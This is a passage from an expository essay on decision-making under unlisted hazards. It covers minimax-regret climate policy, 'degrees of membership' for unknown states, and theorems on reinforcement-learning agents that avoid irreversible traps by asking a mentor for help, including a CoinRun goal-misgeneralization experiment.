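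Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. A single threshold for all catastrophes would treat an accident that kills ten people like one that kills ten billion. If regulators instead lower the threshold in proportion to the number of deaths, they are limiting expected deaths, and are back to weighing harm by its probability. Stefánsson notes that a threshold could escape his proof if it varied enough, but he doubts that such a rule could be coherent and practical without being ad hoc.

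In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson treat it as an unsolved puzzle how a plausible version of the principle could be compatible with a rule for ignoring tiny risks. Sunstein's objection to Gardiner applies here too, because regulators without probabilities may not know whether a risk is small enough to ignore.

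## Climate policy with hazards nobody has listed

A rule for ignoring tiny risks requires probabilities, which are hard to get for climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, which give different forecasts for the same emissions. Scientists usually average the forecasts, although nobody has found a reliable way to weight them. An average often matches past temperatures better than a typical single model does, but Manski points out that the arithmetic of averaging alone can produce this result. He adds that an average usually includes only models whose teams chose to take part.

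In *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) proposed using minimax regret to choose a policy without averaging the models. They treated each of six prominent models as a possible description of the real climate.

### Six models and six policies

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) restates and extends this design. It reduces each climate model to one number, the warming it predicts per tonne of carbon. The warmest model predicts about 55% more warming per tonne than the coolest. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and the damage from warming with the square of the temperature increase.

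For each model, they calculate the series of emission cuts that minimizes the total of costs and damage. This gives six policies, each ideal if its own model is right. A policy's regret is the extra cost it causes if a different model is right.

The regrets below come from the 2022 paper. They are percentages of the present value of all future world output, with costs and damage discounted at 2% a year.

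| Policy designed for | Coolest model is right | Third-coolest model is right | Warmest model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolest model | 0 | 0.063 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Third-coolest model | 0.048 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Warmest model | 0.186 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.186 |

The other three policies have maximum regrets between 0.111 and 0.163, so minimax regret selects the policy for the third-coolest model. This model is no more credible than the others, but its policy is never far from the best one. Making no cuts has a regret of at least 2.4 whichever model is right. These figures fit the main result of the 2021 study, that a government can reach a single, nearly optimal decision without an average forecast.

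The 2022 paper adds uncertainty about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future costs and damage falls. Economists disagree about this rate partly because they disagree about what people owe to later generations. Seven possible rates, from 1% to 7%, give 42 combinations of rate and model. DeCanio and colleagues compare a policy for each combination, plus a policy of no cuts, under nine sets of assumptions about costs and damage. Minimax regret selects a policy designed for a 2% rate in all nine cases, and warming peaks below 2°C in seven of them. For the middle set of assumptions, the selected policy's largest regret is 0.273, more than three times the 0.079 in the table.

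### If none of the six is right

These regrets are limits only if one of the six models is correct. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) see no reason to believe that one is. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out that if the list of states is too short, an option that looks worse than another in every listed state may be better in a missing one.

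Adding more models only partly solves this. In the table, the largest regrets occur when the coolest or the warmest model is right, so adding a seventh model between those two would not increase the largest regrets. A model far outside the range would, but someone would have to build it first. The study also assumes that warming is proportional to total emissions, which leaves out abrupt changes. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, warns that forecasts of climate tipping points are especially doubtful because such events have no historical precedent. He also says that the 2022 study left out uncertainty about future emissions without a climate policy and about the form of the cost and damage formulas.

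### Why an analysis of known risks may be biased

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. In the standard logic of belief and awareness, a person can't believe that there are possibilities she is unaware of. Grant and Quiggin argue that she can still infer this from experience. She has overlooked things before, and she sees other people overlook things she knows about, so she is probably overlooking something now. A regulator who knows the history of CFCs has evidence of this kind.

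Dominitz and Manski quote Grant and Quiggin, who compare an option whose consequences are well understood with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks overestimates the value of the second option. Suppose the calculated benefit is 10 for a new coolant and 9 for an old one. If surprises would on average reduce the new coolant's benefit by 3 and the old one's by 0.5, the expected benefits are 7 and 8.5, so the old coolant is better even though its calculated benefit is lower.

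*The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2004) calls a general version of this claim the incompleteness hypothesis. It holds that estimates from a formal model will usually be too optimistic, and more so when the problem is less well understood. One of Quiggin's examples is planning based on a single most likely forecast. Suppose a sea wall will probably cost 100, but there is a 25% chance that soft ground will raise the cost to 180. A plan based on the most likely cost would budget 100, but the average cost is 120. Quiggin thinks the unlikely events that planners leave out are more often bad than good, and he cites the many projects whose returns fell short of forecasts.

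Quiggin's other examples support the hypothesis less well. He argues that calculations in money ignore people's aversion to risk, and that expected utility ignores the extra weight people may give to extreme outcomes. But both arguments concern attitudes to known outcomes rather than unlisted hazards. He also says that the effect of the extra weight is ambiguous, because people may give it to the best outcomes as well as the worst.

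### Precaution as a constraint on procedure

Quiggin treats precaution as a constraint on the decision procedure, rather than deriving a decision rule from the incompleteness hypothesis. *Climate Change* describes a similar proposal by Grant and Quiggin, in which rules of thumb based on past experience limit what decision makers may conclude from a formal analysis. For example, officials might calculate expected benefits as usual but refuse to approve a poorly understood option on the basis of a small calculated advantage.

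A constraint like this doesn't require quantifying unknown hazards. Peterson's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the constraint doesn't rank options, although one could still check whether the resulting choices are consistent. Its main weakness is that it gives little guidance when both options are poorly understood. Quiggin gives the example of limits on nuclear power that lead to more electricity from coal.

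### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski instead try to include unlisted hazards in the calculation. They start with a list of labelled states and add a residual state that covers everything not on the list. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it belongs among the possibilities that matter. They take the term from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set. In ordinary decision theory, every listed state has a membership of 1 and the residual state has a membership of 0.

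Memberships don't have to add up to 1. A planner could give all six climate models a membership of 1, then raise the residual state from 0 to 0.1 without changing the others. With probabilities, she would have to lower the models' total from 1 to 0.9.

Dominitz and Manski give an example from monetary policy. The economists Cogley and Sargent modelled the US Federal Reserve from 1960 onwards as if it were weighing three theories of the economy. Two of the theories did not exist in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think it would be more accurate to place both in the residual state for 1960.

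Let μ(s) be the membership of state s and w(c, s) the payoff of option c in that state. Dominitz and Manski extend three familiar rules:

- Weighted sum: choose the c with the largest total of μ(s) × w(c, s) over all states.
- Weighted minimax regret: choose the c with the smallest value of max over s of μ(s) × the regret of c in s.
- Weighted maximin: choose the c with the largest value of min over s of μ(s) × w(c, s).

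They propose three conditions for a reasonable rule. First, an option must rank at least as high as another if it is at least as good in every state with positive membership and better in one of them. Second, payoffs in a state with zero membership must not affect the choice. Third, if the rule selects an option that is best in some state, raising only that state's membership must not make the rule switch to an option that isn't best there.

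### Why weighted maximin fails

The weighted sum and weighted minimax regret meet all three conditions, but weighted maximin can violate the last two.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New option | 10 | 4 |
| Safe option | 5 | 5 |

Suppose state 1 has membership 0.2 and state 2 has membership 1. The weighted payoffs are 2 and 4 for the new option, and 1 and 5 for the safe one. The lowest are 2 and 1, so weighted maximin selects the new option. If state 1's membership rises to 1, the lowest payoffs become 4 and 5, and the rule switches to the safe option. But the new option is better in state 1, so making that state more credible should not count against the new option.

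However, a small membership shrinks a positive payoff, which makes the state look worse. If a third state has a membership of 0, every payoff in it becomes 0, and the two options tie because of a state that everyone considers impossible.

Neither problem arises if all payoffs are negative, since a small membership then makes a state look better. (Dominitz and Manski use negative payoffs to illustrate how the last condition is violated, but the switch they describe requires positive ones.) However, the zero point of a payoff scale is often arbitrary. With state 1's membership at 0.2, subtracting 20 from all four payoffs makes weighted maximin select the safe option instead of the new one. The other two rules give the same answer wherever the zero is, because they depend only on differences between options.

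Weighted regret passes the last condition because an option that is best in a state has no regret there. Raising the state's membership can therefore only increase the weighted regret of other options.

### Adding the residual state

Now let both listed states have a membership of 1, and add a residual state with membership m. Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but Dominitz and Manski suggest that a decision maker may be able to bound the difference between the options' payoffs. They call this a problem of "partially known unknowns". Suppose the safe option would be better by between 20 and 80 in that state.

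Without the residual state, the largest regret is 1 for the new option and 5 for the safe one, so minimax regret selects the new option. If the residual state is included with membership m, the new option's largest weighted regret becomes 80m once 80m exceeds 1, while the safe option's stays at 5. The rule switches to the safe option when 80m reaches 5, at m = 0.0625.

In the weighted sum, the new option leads by 14 − 10 = 4 in the listed states, and the residual state reduces this lead by between 20m and 80m. Whatever the true difference, the new option is at least as good if 80m ≤ 4, and the safe option is at least as good if 20m ≥ 4.

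| Membership of residual state | Largest weighted regret, new option | Largest weighted regret, safe option | Minimax regret selects | Lead of new option in weighted sum | Weighted sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 5 | New | 2.4 to 3.6 | New |
| 0.05 | 4 | 5 | New | 0 to 3 | New |
| 0.0625 | 5 | 5 | Tie | −1 to 2.75 | No verdict |
| 0.10 | 8 | 5 | Safe | −4 to 2 | No verdict |
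| 0.20 | 16 | 5 | Safe | −12 to 0 | Safe |

Between 0.05 and 0.2, the weighted sum does not settle which option is better, so the decision maker needs another rule. Minimax regret always gives an answer here, but only because it does not use the lower limit of 20. It would give the same result if the safe option's advantage could be anywhere from 0 to 80.

The climate table works similarly. Suppose the residual state is a world in which warming is much worse than any of the six models predicts. The policy for the warmest model, which has the largest cuts, is the best of the six in that world, and the policy for the third-coolest model falls short of it by up to 2% of future output. Weighted minimax regret then ranks the stronger policy above the weaker one if the residual state's membership is above 0.186 ÷ 2 = 0.093.

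Dominitz and Manski say that the earlier climate studies were too optimistic if warming may exceed every forecast. They suggest adding a residual state in which every policy does worse than in any of the listed states. But this changes the choice only if some policies lose more than others in that state, because a disaster that is equally bad under every policy adds no regret.

### Where the numbers come from

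The decision maker must supply the membership and the limits herself. Dominitz and Manski admit that she may find it hard to give the residual state a membership, and they plan to find out whether real decision makers can use the idea. A probability of 6.25% can be interpreted in terms of bets or frequencies, but it isn't clear what would make a membership of 0.0625 right and one of 0.04 wrong, even though they lead to different choices in the example.

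In the weighted sum, memberships are close to probabilities. Dividing each one by the total gives the residual state a probability of 2.4% when its membership is 0.05, and 9.1% when it is 0.2. Like the principle of insufficient reason, the weighted sum also depends on how people divide up the states. If someone splits state 1 into two identical states and gives each a membership of 1, the new option's lead rises from 4 to 9. Splitting a state this way doesn't affect weighted regret.

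Evidence may not help much either. Dominitz and Manski suggest that a decision maker who uses the weighted sum could update memberships with Bayes' theorem, but they make this suggestion before introducing the residual state. The theorem requires knowing how likely the evidence is in each state, and nobody can work that out for a state with no description.

The upper limit matters even more. If the safe option might be better by 800 instead of 80, minimax regret switches to it at a membership of 0.00625. With no upper limit, any positive membership is enough, much as Taleb and colleagues argue that an infinite loss from ruin outweighs everything else. To set a limit, the decision maker has to know the most damage an unknown hazard could do, which is most plausible when few people or places are exposed. Nobody could have set such a limit for CFCs, but if the researchers in the London antibody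 trial had treated one volunteer first, they would have known that an unforeseen reaction could harm only one person.

### Pleasant surprises

The example assumes that surprises never favour the new option. Suppose instead that, in the residual state, the safe option might be better by up to 80 and the new one by up to 20. The weighted sum then never firmly favours the safe option, however large the membership. Minimax regret still switches at 0.0625, because 80 is more than 20. If each option might be better by up to 80, the two tie above that point. If the new option might be better by up to 100, minimax regret always selects it.

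Grant and Quiggin's argument is about how often surprises are unpleasant, but both extended rules depend only on how large the surprises could be in each direction. If 99 surprises in 100 were bad but the rare good one could be slightly larger, minimax regret would still select the new option. A rule that took frequency into account would need probabilities.

It is also hard to establish how often surprises are unpleasant. Histories of regulation, such as the European Environment Agency's, focus on hazards that people recognised too late. They contain much less about benefits that nobody discovered because a product never reached the market.

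Surprises could favour either rapid or gradual emission cuts. Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid cuts may be the safe option and gradual cuts the one open to bad surprises. But DeCanio and colleagues say that nobody can know whether fusion power, or a technology no one has yet imagined, will become available. A cheap new source of energy could make early cuts look needlessly expensive. In DeCanio and colleagues' illustration of an ideal policy, the world removes more carbon than it emits during the 22nd century. They call large-scale removal highly speculative and note that its effects on agriculture and the climate are uncertain, so a policy that relies on it may also bring bad surprises.

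### Giving the unknown a probability

The economists Karni and Vierø use ordinary probabilities in their theory of growing awareness. When a person discovers a new possibility, she lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so their relative likelihoods stay the same. If she gave rain a probability of 60% and dry weather 40%, and now gives hail 10%, the first two become 54% and 36%. In a 2017 extension, she also expects to make such discoveries. She assigns both a probability and a utility to meeting something she can't yet describe, and the utility may reflect fear or excitement.

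In the example above, suppose she considers the two listed states equally likely and expects the safe option to be better by 50 if something unlisted happens. The new option is better by 2 on average in the listed states. If q is the probability of something unlisted, she should switch to the safe option when 50q exceeds 2 × (1 − q), which means q is above about 3.8%. This method ranks the options for any q, but she has to replace the range from 20 to 80 with a single expected value.

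Dominitz and Manski avoid probabilities because they want rules for people who can't form credible ones. Karni and Vierø's approach gives clearer guidance on what to believe after a discovery, because the old possibilities stay as likely relative to each other as they were before. But a regulator can revise her probabilities this way only after someone has identified the new hazard, and by the time scientists identified the hazard from CFCs, the gases were already in the atmosphere.

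## A learner in a world with traps, alone and with a mentor

Like the regulators who faced CFCs, an agent that learns purely by trial and error discovers a hazard only by running into it. Theorists have proved results about how badly such an agent can do in a world with traps and how much a mentor can help.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

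Suppose every step in Heaven is worth 1 and every step in Hell is worth 0, and the agent will spend T steps in one of them. In world A the left action leads to Heaven, and in world B the right action does. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p) × T in world A and p × T in world B. These add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2 for any algorithm.

| First action | Expected regret in world A | Expected regret in world B |
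|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | T |
| Right | T | 0 |
| Toss a coin | T/2 | T/2 |
| Fallback worth 0.5 a step | T/2 | T/2 |

The agent's average regret per step in the worse world is at least 0.5 however long it runs, so its regret cannot be sublinear. The agent learns which world it is in after one step, but by then it can't use the knowledge. Always playing safe doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then misses Heaven and never learns anything.

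In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes the same argument with a similar pair of mirrored worlds. She adds that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than sublinear regret. It requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, even if that is Hell. Cohen and colleagues prove that this goal is also dangerous if the agent has to reach it in every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

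The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent keeps trying everything. Suppose it has pulled a red lever five times and got nothing. One computable world matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth pull. An agent that never pulled the lever again would always do worse than it could in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to pull again, and after the sixth pull the same reasoning applies to the seventh. The proof assumes that the real world never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

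If each pull has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent is certain to destroy itself eventually. It can't protect itself by learning to avoid the deadly options, because it has to keep going back to them.

According to the theorem, the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or run out of recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitation". An advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they point out that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The theorem sets no time limit for either outcome, so the agent could still have a long and useful life.

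A sensible agent has to leave some questions open, and Cohen and two colleagues show that a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and maximises expected reward, may do so. As a child, one of the three faced such a question when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

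In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Trying again would then give an average reward of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a permanent reward of 1. Whether it stops in time to avoid a real trap depends on its initial probabilities.

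### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make learning possible into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent has outside help. For the mushroom gatherer, these are an antidote, a guidebook and an experienced friend.

Most theorists assume that errors are recoverable. Cohen and colleagues think that one form of this assumption, ergodicity (the agent can get from any state to any other), has hidden the problem of safe exploration. Algorithms designed for noise that follows a bell curve often do only slightly worse when it doesn't. But those designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in the real world, because their design ignores the possibility of catastrophic failure.

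An agent with enough prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe, can explore within those limits. Kosoy points out that people already have this knowledge for any task a person can do. But much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so she prefers to keep a person available for the agent to ask.

### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is likely to hand control to a mentor and watch. Otherwise it does whatever its current beliefs recommend. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. This probability falls because it depends on how much Mentee expects to learn, and Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep learning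 at a constant rate.

In one experiment, a simplified Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and others were traps that gave −30 on every step after the agent entered. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. On average it collected more reward than the mentor, because it could stay near the rewards it found. It also collected more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

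This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee might still wrongly generalise from what it has seen and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put a limit on the chance of catastrophe itself. At each step, their agent sees an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what he would do and the agent copies him. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

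An agent that accepts an extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step has an average shortfall of only 0.001, but it is almost sure to cause a catastrophe over 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. In practice, designers planning a longer run have to make the agent more careful from the start.

They prove that in general this is impossible unless the agent keeps asking at a constant rate. If the agent asks less and less often, so that the number of questions grows sublinearly with time, then in some worlds it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would.

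The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and two actions. It divides the inputs into equal sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. The danger can rise only gradually with distance, so a mistake in a narrow section is less dangerous than one in a wide section. Suppose the danger rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the agent takes 1,000,000 steps and can ask 1,000 questions.

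| Number of sections | Sections the agent can't ask about | Average risk from a wrong action | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1 in 4,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 400,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 4,000,000 | 88% |

With 1,000 sections, the agent can ask once in each and never make a mistake. With 1,000,000, it guesses in almost all of them, but its mistakes are nearly harmless. In between, it guesses often enough, and each wrong guess is dangerous enough, for the risks to add up. If the agent asks less often as the run gets longer, some number of sections will always fall in this middle range.

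### Mentors whose rules can be learned

In that proof, knowing what the mentor does in 9,999 sections doesn't help the agent in the last one. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. Suppose the agent knows that its mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, but doesn't know the distance. If the mentor brakes at 20 metres and not at 40, the agent knows what to do below 20 and above 40, and a few more questions will narrow the range in between.

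Theorists measure how varied the possible rules are by their VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the mentor's choices could form every possible combination. The VC dimension is 1 for the braking rule, because a mentor who brakes at 40 metres also brakes at 20. It grows without limit for the rules in the impossibility proof as the number of sections increases.

Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the rate of asking both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are sufficiently spread out. An adversary who could choose every obstacle's exact distance could always pick one inside the remaining gap, so in that case the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. These are the usual conditions for learning when no mistake is catastrophic. So, in this model, an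 agent that could learn the mentor's rule without the danger can also learn it with the danger, as long as it can ask the mentor.

The agent has to know in advance which rules the mentor might be following. If it assumes the mentor uses a single braking distance, but the mentor also brakes for ice, the guarantee no longer applies.

### What similar situations have in common

Plaut and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent moves through a Markov decision process with traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets it. At each step it sees its state, decides whether to ask the mentor, and then acts. The mentor and the agent start from the same state but then follow separate paths. So if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step, even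 if the agent does the best anyone could do in Hell.

Both papers assume what they call local generalization, meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's advice for one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

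Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The cancer risk is probably much the same for both. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption can still hold, but only under a measure of distance that puts the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it needs a reliable way to find out how far its present state is from the states it has asked about.

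It is hard for a learner to recognize what is unfamiliar when the hazards are unknown. A deadly mushroom may look almost the same as an edible one, and a gatherer who doesn't know which features matter can't tell that it is unfamiliar. CFCs likewise looked safe because the usual safety tests didn't measure their effect on the ozone layer.

### The three reductions

The proof has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. For example, in a run of 10,000 steps where each state is a single number and L is 1, the agent is allowed about 1,000 random questions. It treats a state as unfamiliar if that state is more than 0.01 from the relevant earlier ones.

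- **Learning from some of the answers.** The proof starts with an ordinary algorithm that hears the right answer after every step. The agent instead asks at random on one step in ten, and the algorithm learns only from those steps. This multiplies the number of mistakes by up to ten. If the original algorithm would make one mistake in 1,000 steps, the new one makes at most about 10 in 10,000.
- **Asking when a state is unfamiliar.** Before it follows the algorithm's suggestion, the agent looks for a nearby state where the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none within 0.01, it asks. Any mistake it still makes adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe, so ten mistakes add at most 0.1.
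- **From safety to reward.** The regret in reward is at most about 10,000 times this total, or 1,000.

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't usually bring high reward, since an agent that does nothing may be safe. It does here because the agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore also holds if "catastrophe" means ending up in a worse state than the mentor would have. Plaut and colleagues divide the lost reward into the part due to being in worse states and the part due to acting worse in them, and show that the guarantee limits both.

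### What the bound promises

When n numbers describe each state, regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After 10,000 steps, this gives a regret of about 1,000 for n = 1 and 4,600 for n = 5, out of a maximum of 10,000. Each percentage below is both the regret as a share of that maximum and the share of steps on which the agent asks.

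| Steps | 1 dimension | 5 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 46% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 32% | 72% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 52% |

Reaching 10% takes 10^(2n+2) steps in n dimensions. That is 10⁴² steps in 20 dimensions, and a camera image has far more than 20. The agent has to ask about states throughout the space before most of it becomes familiar, which takes many more questions in higher dimensions. If it instead accepts a looser standard of familiarity, each mistake may be more harmful.

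Even in one dimension, the table makes the guarantee look better than it is, because it omits a factor of at least the natural logarithm of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps, that logarithm is about 9, so a regret of 1,000 becomes more than 9,000. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient under these assumptions, but it guarantees almost nothing for runs of ordinary length.

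Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also note that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for worlds where every error is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. So the traps are not the reason that the bounds are so weak in high dimensions.

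### Smaller worlds and better advisors

Kosoy had already obtained a guarantee for worlds with traps, but only for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which resembles a *de minimis* rule and carries a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and adopts a plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.

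Her advisor has to be "sane", meaning he never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent's regret is then small when measured against the best possible policy, not just against the advisor's. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions would be enough, because the agent learns from him which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best.

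*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. The learner names a policy and asks to see what would happen if someone followed it from the current state. Showing this for a dangerous policy would presumably require an accurate simulator. The figures below ignore constants and assume that Kosoy's agent effectively plans 10,000 steps ahead.

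| | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The advisor acts for the agent | Trial runs of a policy the agent names | The mentor shows his action |
| Number of states | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Regret over 10,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Amount of help | 10 actions | 9 steps of trial runs | 1,000 answers |

The constants can change this comparison completely. Kosoy's bound includes the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with 100 hypotheses her figures rise by a factor of at least 1,000. Her agent would have to plan more than a trillion steps ahead for the bound on regret to be meaningful. Maillard and colleagues' constant depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that both the regret and the number of trial runs in that method are linear in the worst case.

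### What the mentor has to know

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their guarantee is only as good as the mentor's judgement. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still have zero regret by this measure. For example, an agent that learned to choose refrigerants from a chemist in 1950 might have recommended CFCs, which were later found to deplete the ozone layer.

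They reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This resembles the Wingspread Statement's rule on the burden of proof. Somebody has to show that the mentor is safe before the agent starts, and the theorem doesn't help them show it.

Still, a mentor can protect an agent from some hazards he doesn't know about. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid very dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if someone proposed them. An agent that explores only by watching such a person avoids those sequences too, while an agent that chooses its own experiments and lets him veto the dangerous ones might not. Kosoy's agent gets a similar benefit by taking only actions that the advisor might take himself.

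Habit helps less when doing nothing is also dangerous. If a spreading infection causes lasting damage each day it goes untreated, an advisor who waits is not sane in Kosoy's sense, because the lost value can't be recovered. A sane advisor has to know the right treatment and start it in time.

Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. They can do this because they know a lot about how children get hurt, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of chemical or machine.

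The mentor also has to be available. In five dimensions, he would have to answer the learner on nearly half of the first 10,000 steps. Liaw and Plaut study agents that learn without a mentor partly because a capable mentor may be too expensive to provide at scale.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent with a good mentor still has to recognise when it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall because it had learned to go right rather than to find the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, served as the mentor.

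The researchers tried five ways of asking for help when the first agent was unsure what to do, each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than no help. But the agent usually asked at the wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful. Asking when a detector found something unusual in the agent's internal representation of the game worked about as well as asking at random.

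Trinh and colleagues then trained two more systems, on the test levels themselves, to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random asking, so good timing was possible. The system given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to ask mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation did not include the coin. The coin's position had never mattered during training, because going right was always enough.

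Designers can't train an agent on situations they haven't foreseen. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem, in which the agent trains without the expert and then meets changed environments.

The CoinRun result is a problem for any method that requires the agent to detect unfamiliar states, although CoinRun is one simple game and missing a coin is not a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this reliably. If the agent's representation leaves out the feature that makes a situation dangerous, the situation looks familiar and the agent doesn't ask the mentor for help.

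## Agents that hold back from what is unfamiliar

An agent with nobody to ask can still refuse to act. Suppose it can either abstain, for a payoff of 0, or commit to a plan that will gain 10 or lose 90, and it has no idea which outcome is more likely.

| | Plan works | Plan fails | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Commit | 10 | −90 | −90 | 90 |

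The agent always abstains under maximin. It also abstains under minimax regret if it has to pick one option outright, but it can lower its maximum expected regret by randomising. If it commits with probability p, its expected regret is 10 × (1 − p) if the plan works and 90 × p if it fails. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, which makes the expected regret 9 in either case. Manski derives the same fraction for dividing patients between two treatments.

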